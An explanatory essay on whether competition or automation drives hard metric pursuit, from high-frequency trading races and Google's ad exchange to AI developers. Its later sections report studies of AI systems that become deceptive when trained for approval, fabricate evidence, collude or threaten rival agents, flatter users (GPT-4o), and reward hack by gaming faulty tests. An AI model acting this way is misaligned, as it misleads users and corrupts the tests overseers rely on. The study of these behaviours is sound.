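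An invented example shows why firms keep paying for speed. Six equally fast firms share £60 million a year in race profits, so each earns £10 million. An upgrade costs £8 million a year and wins every race against firms that don't have it. A firm that upgrades alone earns £52 million. Once all six have upgraded, they split the races as before and earn £2 million each. A firm that then gave up its upgrade would win no races and earn nothing, so all six keep paying for it.

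Buying these upgrades is almost purely business stealing, because reacting a few microseconds sooner to public news creates hardly anything extra for the firms to share. In the two-platform game, by contrast, compulsive design could draw extra hours from sleep or television. Someone who owned all six firms wouldn't buy the upgrades unless market makers were becoming fast enough to cancel their offers in time.

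But the race also depends on automation. The first-come, first-served rule dates from the era of human trading. Two brokers who heard the same news on a trading floor reacted at roughly the same time, and nobody could have measured a lead of ten millionths of a second. Computers can, so the rule began to reward leads too small for people to notice.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data record completed trades and cancellations but not failed attempts, so they don't reveal whether the winner of a race had any competitors. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained messages that include the failed attempts from the London Stock Exchange through a legal request. Their data cover every message about the companies in the FTSE 350 share index for nine weeks in autumn 2015. They looked for moments when several firms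 tried to take or cancel the same quote and some of them failed.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 stock | 537, about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5–10 microseconds (millionths of a second) |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Value of an average race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |

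In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after a loser's, because small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed their order. Firms were competing over time differences so small that these delays could determine who won.

Individual races earn small profits that add up to a large total. Race profits came to about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, or £53 per £1 million. The average spread that traders paid was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by about 17%. Extending the result to stock markets worldwide gives race profits of roughly $5 billion a year.

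That global figure is extrapolated from one exchange in one autumn, and the results also depend on what counts as a race. Races made up 44% of trading volume in FTSE 100 stocks under the broadest definition tested, which used a window of up to three milliseconds.

Six firms won 82% of races and accounted for 87% of the losses, so they were mostly beating each other. A handful of rivals seems to be enough to keep such a race going. Other traders bore part of the cost, since the top six did about 80% of the trading that took quotes in races but had posted only about 42% of the quotes that were taken.

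### Auctions that remove the reward for being first

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price. Orders that arrive during the same period would be treated equally, regardless of which came first.

Suppose one firm is 10 microseconds faster than the others. With an auction every tenth of a second, its lead matters only if the news breaks in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, about one time in 10,000. In all other cases, the market maker has time to cancel. Even if the stale offer at £10.00 is still there, several firms have to outbid each other for it in the same auction. That pushes the price toward £10.01, and the market maker keeps most of the £2.

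Batch auctions are a useful test because they keep automated trading and rival firms but remove the advantage of being slightly faster. If firms then stop spending on speed, automation and competition together were not enough to cause the race for speed. It also required a rule that made speed profitable.

The most direct evidence on spending comes from a laboratory study, *Experiments in high-frequency trading* (2019), in which participants traded in an artificial market and could pay for a faster connection. They spent less on speed under batch auctions than under continuous trading, and there was less predatory trading and lower transaction costs. The participants' stakes were presumably far smaller than a trading firm's, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

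Some exchanges have tried a milder remedy called a speed bump, which delays incoming messages by a fixed or random amount. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) describes an asymmetric version that gives market makers a tiny head start by delaying only the orders that might be used to snipe outdated quotes. Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain (2018) found in *Effects of a Speed Bump on Market Quality and Exchange Competition* that traders reacted more slowly to market changes after one exchange introduced a speed bump. Quick reactions are one sign of harder pursuit, so this sign weakened even though trading was still automated.

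### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions about every five seconds to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, where the trading rules didn't change.

The study splits the cost of a trade into two parts. Price impact is how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after the trade, so sniping increases it. The realized spread is what remains to cover the market maker's other costs and profit.

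| Cost in basis points | Batch auctions | Continuous trading |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| Realized spread | 17.7 | 15.1 |
| Total cost to the trader | 22.4 | 23.5 |

These are simple averages for Taiwan. After adjusting for what happened in Korea and for changes in volume, volatility and trade size, Indriawan and colleagues estimate that price impact rose by 36.4% and the total cost by 5.1%. Price impact rose most in heavily traded stocks, which probably offer more chances to race. In less heavily traded stocks, a lower realized spread offset the increase, so traders paid about the same as before.

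The pandemic was spreading in the same month, which could have distorted the results. Korea is a sensible comparison because it had a similar early outbreak and response. Indriawan and colleagues also left February, March and April out of their main test, and got similar results when they included them. They didn't observe individual races, though, so they inferred sniping from market makers' losses.

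Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) describes the same event as a success. It reports that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, spreads narrowed, and volume rose by an extra 15% compared with Hong Kong. Citadel Securities is a large market maker, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Two of its figures are weaker than they look. It estimates the spread from how much prices moved over two minutes, whereas Indriawan and colleagues used the prices of actual trades. The 15% comes from subtracting Hong Kong's 80% growth from Taiwan's 95%, but relative to Hong Kong, Taiwan's volume grew by only about 8% (1.95 divided by 1.80). The finding on shares available is harder to dismiss, although it is based on offers at five price levels, while Indriawan and colleagues looked only at the best prices and found slightly fewer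 shares there.

Batch auctions may also have drawbacks, even if they end a wasteful race. *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* (2023) links greater use of very short auctions to smaller losses from sniping, but also to lower liquidity (trades moved prices more) and prices that reflected information less well.

Trading firms can't end the speed race alone, and the exchanges that could end it would lose revenue, because they earn more when trading volume is higher. Indriawan and colleagues found that volume rose after Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading, probably because of latency arbitrage. By 2021, Cboe was the only US exchange operator with permission to run batch auctions for shares, and it planned to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges, alongside continuous trading.

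The Taiwanese result supports a modified version of the competition view, in which racing can increase without more rivals. Sniping increased after the exchange changed what traders could win by being fast. Speed had nearly the opposite effect at German gas stations, where quick reactions by pricing software seem to have made price cuts pointless.

### The New York floor closure

On the same day as Taiwan's switch, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically. This was close to a test of automation alone, since the closure removed people from the floor while the exchange's listed companies and rivals stayed the same.

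Closing the trading floor removed only some of the people, however. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), computers already handled about 80% of the exchange's volume. Its designated market makers, who have a duty to keep trading orderly, kept working from elsewhere, but the floor brokers, who trade on behalf of clients, had to stop.

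In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025) compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks whose trading didn't depend on the floor. After the floor closed, spreads widened and prices strayed further from their apparent true values. These pricing errors increased by 2–6%, according to a University at Buffalo summary (2023). In that summary, Roesch said the floor mattered because it helped people pass on information that computers couldn't, and because clients could give their brokers some latitude.

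Ringgenberg and colleagues examined the first explanation using two partial reopenings with different rules, and concluded that meeting in person transfers valuable information. In an earlier draft, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, they found the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when the work is least routine.

Yet Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the closing auction improved in some ways without the brokers. Before the closure, brokers could add or cancel orders in the last ten minutes, when almost nobody else could. During the closure, the exchange had matched 84% of the auction's eventual volume by 3:55 p.m., up from 56%, and the price it announced then was about 31% closer to the final one. Both changes disappeared when the floor reopened on 26 May.

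These results don't necessarily conflict. Ringgenberg and colleagues measured the quality of trading and prices, while Hu and Murphy measured how well the exchange's announcements predicted the final auction. People's judgment may have improved trading and prices, even if their involvement also caused confusion that made the announcements less accurate.

Neither result is much evidence about whether people pursue profit less hard than software does. The closure shows that people can be useful in an automated market, but the brokers helped because of what they knew, not because they declined to exploit anyone. In the closing auction they used a timing advantage, as the snipers do, and Hu and Murphy estimate that the brokers' special orders brought the exchange $52–101 million in extra fees in 2018.

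An earlier change at the same exchange comes closer to testing human restraint. At the end of 2006 the NYSE greatly expanded electronic trading, and the floor shrank. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* reports that execution became faster, but trading costs rose and floor traders cooperated less. People who deal with each other every day have a reason not to take advantage of a colleague's bad moment, because they may need a favor later, while a firm racing for a stale quote has no such reason. This is decent evidence that automation weakened one kind of human restraint, although that restraint rested partly on self-interest.

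### How an ad auction works

Ad exchanges resemble stock exchanges in several ways. When someone opens a web page, the publisher's ad server (the software that chooses an ad for each space) can offer the space to one or more exchanges. Each exchange collects bids from software acting for advertisers. The highest bid usually wins, and its ad appears as the page finishes loading.

Advertisers rarely set these bids individually. They give the software a target, such as a maximum cost per sale, and it works out what each chance to show an ad is worth. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $20 per sale. The software bids 2 cents if it predicts that a reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of buying after seeing the ad, and 10 cents if it predicts a 1 in 200 chance. A person buying the same advertising by hand might have agreed on one price for a week of space. The software now applies the metric each time an ad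 could be shown, which is one sign of harder pursuit.

The target is still a proxy, because the shop wants extra sales but the software counts sales that follow an ad. A reader who has already put shoes in her basket might have a 50% chance of buying them without the ad and a 51% chance with it. The software bids $10.20 (51% of $20), although the ad is worth only 20 cents (1% of $20) to the shop.

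If the shop pays what it bids, each recorded sale costs $20 and the report looks fine, but each extra sale costs $1,020. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the proxy does little to advance the goal.

This mistake can happen without a rival, so it fits the automation view. Competition could even help correct it. A second shoe shop that bid only for extra sales would lose the auction for this reader and save its money, and over time it should have lower costs. But its marketing manager would have fewer recorded sales to show for the budget, which might be hard to defend to a boss who trusts the report. The correction depends on someone measuring extra sales, for instance by withholding ads from a random group of readers.

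### Header bidding and Google's exchange

Advertisers competed with each other in these auctions, but the exchanges running them didn't compete on equal terms. Publishers' ad servers once tended to approach exchanges one after another and accept the first offer that was high enough. A publisher could accept $2 per thousand views from one exchange without learning that another would have paid $3.

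Publishers responded with header bidding, in which code near the top of the web page requests bids from several exchanges at once, before the ad server chooses. The exchanges then have to bid against each other, and the publisher in this example gets the $3.

Google ran both a leading ad server, DFP, and an exchange, AdX. A practice called "First Look" gave AdX the chance to buy an ad space before other exchanges. Another, "Last Look", let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own. Suppose the best rival bid is $3 per thousand views and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $5. With Last Look, AdX can win with $3.01. Without it, AdX might bid $4 to be safe, and the publisher would earn about a dollar more per thousand views.

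The snipers in London profited from acting first and AdX from acting last, rather than from offering a better price. Trading firms had to keep buying their advantage, while Google could write its own into the rules of its ad server.

On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the worldwide markets for two open-web display advertising products, publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied them together. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the ruling covered dozens of policies that disadvantaged competitors, and that publishers overpaid as a result.

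The ad exchange case against Google supports the market-power view more strongly than the FTC's case against Meta, because here the court did find monopolies. The Justice Department and the states suing with it also presented evidence that whenever Google phased out a policy its customers disliked, it devised another to favor itself. If that is right, people at a dominant firm persistently pursued revenue, and software carried out the rules they wrote. It is less clear that they felt safe from rivals. Header bidding threatened to take business from AdX, so some of the pressure may have come from a competitor's progress.

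Automated bidding didn't require competing exchanges. The shoe shop's software would make the same calculation whether it sent its bids to one exchange or ten. The number of exchanges does affect how much of the shop's money the publisher receives.

### The remedies of September 2026

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports. She ordered changes in Google's conduct instead:

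- Publishers can use Google's ad server without using AdX to reach Google's advertisers.
- The ad server must work with other exchanges as well as it works with AdX, and share real-time auction data with them. This includes Prebid, whose software publishers use for header bidding.
- AdWords, Google's most popular tool for buying ads, may not steer bids toward Google's own products unless that serves an advertiser's goal for return on investment.

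The last exception matters because software chooses the route, even though people set the advertiser's target. Someone will have to check whether bids sent to AdX serve that target, and the main evidence may be Google's own predictions.

Montoya, a critic of the decision, notes that the rules last six years, not the 15 the government wanted, and don't cover DV360, the tool that many large advertisers use. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports that the European Commission disagrees with Brinkema and believes only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem. The US Justice Department praised much of the decision but did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

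If Google complies, the order will increase competition between exchanges while leaving automation about the same, creating a natural experiment. The competition view implies that exchanges will push harder on whatever wins them business, while the market-power view implies that Google will take a smaller cut and publishers will keep more.

Researchers would need a comparison group. EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* describes the remedy as worldwide, so they couldn't use another country. They might instead use the exemption for DV360, comparing prices and fees on ads bought through AdWords with those on ads bought through DV360, before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect because large and small advertisers differ, but they also differed before the order.

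### Sites built to carry ads

Some publishers pursue almost nothing but ad revenue. Their articles exist only to hold ads, often as slideshows that spread a few facts over many pages. Most of their readers arrive through links the publishers paid to place elsewhere.

Suppose a slideshow site pays 4 cents for each visitor. If a visitor clicks through 20 pages with five ads on each, and each ad earns a tenth of a cent, the site collects 10 cents and makes a profit of 6. A newspaper might show her one article with five better-paid ads and earn 1.5 cents. The newspaper gives up money for the sake of its readers and reputation, but the slideshow site has no regular readers or reputation to protect, so it has no such reason to limit its ads.

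The greed of the people who run these slideshow sites is nothing new, but automated buying gave them customers. It removed a restraint on the buyer's side without anyone having to decide to remove it. A salesperson who offered a shoe shop one of a hundred ad spaces in a slideshow would have had to show someone the page, and many buyers would have refused to put their brand there. Bidding software works from a reader, a space and a predicted result. If its target is a weak proxy, such as whether the ad appeared on screen, a slideshow may even score well.

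Competition then makes the pages worse. At 4 cents per visitor, the site must show at least 40 ads to break even. If similar sites bid for the same visitors and push the price to 8 cents, the site must show at least 80. An owner who showed only 50 would lose 3 cents on every visitor and soon have to stop.

In the earlier example of an app with a good rival, competition reduced ad load because users could switch to the rival. These sites compete by paying for visitors instead of pleasing them, so they lose very little when a visitor dislikes the page and never returns. Whether competition restrains ad load therefore depends on whether users choose which site they visit.

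Advertisers can restore some restraint with a rule that blocks a site from every later auction once a manager has seen one of these pages. Such a rule is more thorough than a salesperson's embarrassment, but the owner can put the same slideshow on a new site, and the software will bid there until someone looks at the page.

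## What the answer implies for competing AI developers

Managers at an AI developer such as OpenAI may chase users, revenue or scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that customers use to compare models. Training also makes the model itself pursue a metric, by adjusting it to earn a higher reward. The reward is a score for the model's output, and may come from people's ratings, automatic tests or another model.

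Most of the earlier cases are about managers' decisions. Feed software always shows the top-scoring post, but people chose the score. When Meta was losing users to TikTok, people, not the software, decided to staff Reels heavily and, if one former engineer is right, to allow more borderline posts. If competition explains most of these cases, they are weaker evidence that capable automated systems maximize by nature. An AI system could still pursue its goal only loosely, like Grace's pseudo-agents.

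This is only mildly reassuring, because AI developers compete with each other too. A developer that fears losing users may train its model with a reward that makes it more appealing and less honest, which then affects every conversation the model has. Competition between companies could therefore produce the kind of model people worry about, even if capable AI has no natural tendency to maximize a metric.

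Researchers can separate the effects of competition and automation on metric pursuit more cleanly in language models than in companies, because they can change the reward, the rivals and the penalty for failure one at a time, but few have done so.

### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to please simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

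The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. Another language model simulated twenty people, who each commented on both versions and picked one. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the version most of them preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict their comments.

The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

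| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts but fell by more than a quarter in Llama's. Some of the other large percentage changes are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40%, which is about four more pitches in a test of 1,024 products. Training also made both models' campaign statements more populist, though people may disagree about whether that is harmful.

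Some of the study's best-known pairs of figures combine results from different experiments. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures come from the same experiment.

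El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Harmful content rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 for the original audience. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average. The trained models' gains in sales and elections were larger than with the original audience, so greater success with an audience doesn't always require more deception.

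The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result.

### Does the harm require a rival?

The experiment is often relevant to arguments about competition, but its training involved no rival. The same model wrote both versions and learned from the preferred one. A separate opponent, the untrained model, was used only to measure the gains. A monopolist could train a sales model the same way by asking customers to choose between two drafts of its own pitch.

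To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare two groups of models with the same audience and training method, one facing a rival seller and the other facing customers who could only buy or walk away. El and Zou showed that optimizing for approval can increase deception, but they did not run this comparison, so their results don't show what competition adds. Competition may still explain why a company would choose to train a model this way.

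The closest thing to the missing control is an experiment with a single persuader. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The model received a list of evidence and had three turns to convince a simulated juror. Its reward was essentially the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

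After 100 training steps against a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The smaller of the two main models raised the juror's probability by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 afterward. No rival prosecutor was competing for the juror's belief, so optimizing for that belief was enough to increase fabrication.

Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief, and the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. During training, the models also became worse at recognizing their own fabrications, so at least some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than lies.

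Other experiments introduce competition through instructions alone. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models debate and told each one that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. On persuasive essays, a combined score for boasting, insults, alarmist language and flattery rose from 0.27 to 1.18, while the score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On questions with a definite answer, bad behavior increased much less, from 0.07 to 0.19.

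But that instruction combined rivalry with a threat of removal, and the threat can change behavior by itself. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that take a series of actions with little supervision. Each worked alone, choosing internet memes to invest in. When survival in the simulation depended on hitting a financial target, all ten models tested chose harmful memes more often, by an average of about 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.1, the share of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%.

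Sakib and colleagues identify the elimination rule as the main cause. These agents resemble the English hospital managers who could lose their jobs for missing a target even without a competing hospital. When several agents did compete in tournaments, the ethical ones finished higher overall.

Misconduct can be common among competing agents even without special training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. About a fifth of those emails concerned collusion, so some agents were trying to end the competition.

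The models earned an average of $1,447 with rivals and $3,076 when they ran a business alone, which suggests the competition was real. The comparison covers profits and survival, but not honesty. Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email when they were low on stock or had recently received such an email from the same agent. Falling revenue had no clear effect, although there was little data on it.

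*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports another experiment with competing agents, in which agents bidding for contracts had a deception rate above 0.84 before they had adapted to the competition. Explicitly permitting deception made them deceive more but didn't help them win.

The best support for the idea that competition has an independent effect comes from selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), one set of market conditions led a population of agents to use less text and answer less accurately, though nobody told the agents how payment worked, set them a reward or gave them feedback. This resembles the earlier selection argument about restrained and compulsive apps.

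### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

The experiments mostly concern existing models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead examines how much safety developers would give up to build a powerful AI first.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

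Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that A's capability is 1.4 and B's is 1.0. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.9. B could beat that with a safety level just below 0.1. That would mean a 90% chance of disaster, but B would still prefer it to certain defeat.

A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.4, where B could overtake it only by making disaster certain. A wins with a 60% chance of disaster, although it was the better team from the start. If its lead had been 1 or more, it could have won with complete safety.

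When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the calculation is different. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning and then bearing the extra risk. The two balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

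or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having more teams makes disaster more likely. So does having more information, which they found surprising, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a specific reason to cut safety. Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. With five teams and no information, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

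The rule about the number of teams has an exception. The chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five when each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, which makes skill matter much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In this model, a lone team would choose complete safety, because the only reason to skip precautions is to beat a rival. The model therefore assumes that competition causes all the danger. Google's 2019 dispute over query growth is a reason to doubt this, since revenue targets put pressure on managers even at a dominant firm. The model also assumes that a team knows how to make its AI safe if it chooses to.

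*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' unsafe choices in a simplified race to falling behind and to the opponent's behaviour. But these patterns came from exploratory analysis, and every version of the game included a rival, so the experiment doesn't settle how much having a rival matters.

Newer theory also complicates the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In this model, high risk rules out perpetual racing, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models firms whose latest capabilities stay hidden from others for some time, as often happens in practice.

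These findings probably don't contradict the older one. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't make agreements with the others. Firms that have agreed to slow down need to see whether the others are doing so. Knowing a rival's capability may therefore be dangerous when firms have no agreement, but necessary once they do.

### What developers do about their rivals

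OpenAI's safety policy allows for changes in response to competitors. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

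The announcement attached four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. The Decoder notes that it appeared soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

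OpenAI wrote the clause in advance, so it is fairly good evidence that the company expects competition to affect its safeguards, but not that it has weakened any of them because of a rival. Publishing any adjustment would at least let outsiders check when competition was the stated reason.

The condition about overall risk may restrain a single company better than an industry. Suppose five developers each relax a safeguard after a sixth releases a dangerous system, and each change adds one percentage point to the chance of a serious accident. Each company might call its own contribution small, but together they would add about five points. If each company only has to be somewhat safer than the least careful developer, that developer's level of safety determines how safe the others have to be.

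In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The competitive case for such a change resembles the two-platform game. A developer that pauses alone gives up its lead, and the public still faces the risks from other developers' models.

Critics weren't persuaded. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), reports on a November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision.

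The critics are right that a developer that keeps going because of its rivals also keeps those rivals going, as the race model makes clear. But this doesn't establish that one developer pausing alone would have slowed the others, because they would still have had reasons to race if they were close to one another.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a change to GPT-4o's training, released in an update on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

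The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Thumbs-up ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, but people often like being agreed with.

A small change in the weight of a reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Training would then push the model toward flattery wherever similar scores applied.

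People had a chance to stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. Users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different people and compare the results, and the company launched the update.

This episode partly fits the automation view, because training spread a flaw in the reward across a huge number of conversations. But people chose the new reward and gave the favorable test results more weight than the testers' unease. OpenAI's explanations don't blame a competitor. Its managers may have wanted to keep users from leaving, or they may have trusted a number more than an impression they couldn't measure.

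Users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, whereas Instagram took years to turn on break reminders for teenagers by default. Flattery was easy for users to notice and embarrassing for the company. A reward that made people depend on a chatbot without annoying them might have lasted much longer.

### Cheating among AI agents

AI does a growing share of the leading labs' research, so more of the work passes between agents without a person looking at each step. What the agents learn from one another therefore becomes important.

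*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions and cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

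Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence.

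Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. These experiments had no customers or rival firms, and no agent faced removal for a low score.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat there, 59 then cheated, probably because the record showed them a method that worked on the test. Agents also seem to have treated acceptance as permission, because they copied the same cheat more often when the record labeled it accepted.

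Cheating spread through larger groups as well. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and one agent was required to cheat in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

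These results support part of the automation view. Software can pursue a score by forbidden means without any market pressure, and the behavior can spread faster than people can review it. But the results don't show that removing human judgment made the cheating worse, because no group of people did the same task for comparison. People also break rules more often when they see others get away with it.

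Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, although another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did. A model can evidently restrain itself, so "automation" is too broad a description of the danger. The danger depends on how reliably a model restrains itself when other agents are doing well without restraint.

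### Remedies for competition

If competition is the main reason developers take risks, they need agreements or common rules. A rule that applies to everyone lets a company be careful without falling behind a less careful one. Batch auctions did something similar in trading by removing the reward for being slightly faster.

Some common rules already exist. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and covers risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These rules can raise the minimum standard for the developers they cover, but they don't necessarily limit how fast those developers move.

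Countries could also agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when self-interest might lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a simplified example of the main idea, winning safely is worth 1 to a country and a disaster is worth 0. If both countries hold back, they have equal chances of winning and there is no disaster. If one races alone, it wins 80% of the time, but 15% of its wins end in disaster.

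When a safe loss is worth 0.8, each country gets 0.9 if both hold back and 0.84 if it races alone, so neither has a reason to break the moratorium. When a safe loss is worth nothing, each gets 0.5 if both hold back and 0.68 if it races alone, so both are tempted to race. Enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Sharing the benefits of AI could make an agreement easier to keep, because losing would be less bad.

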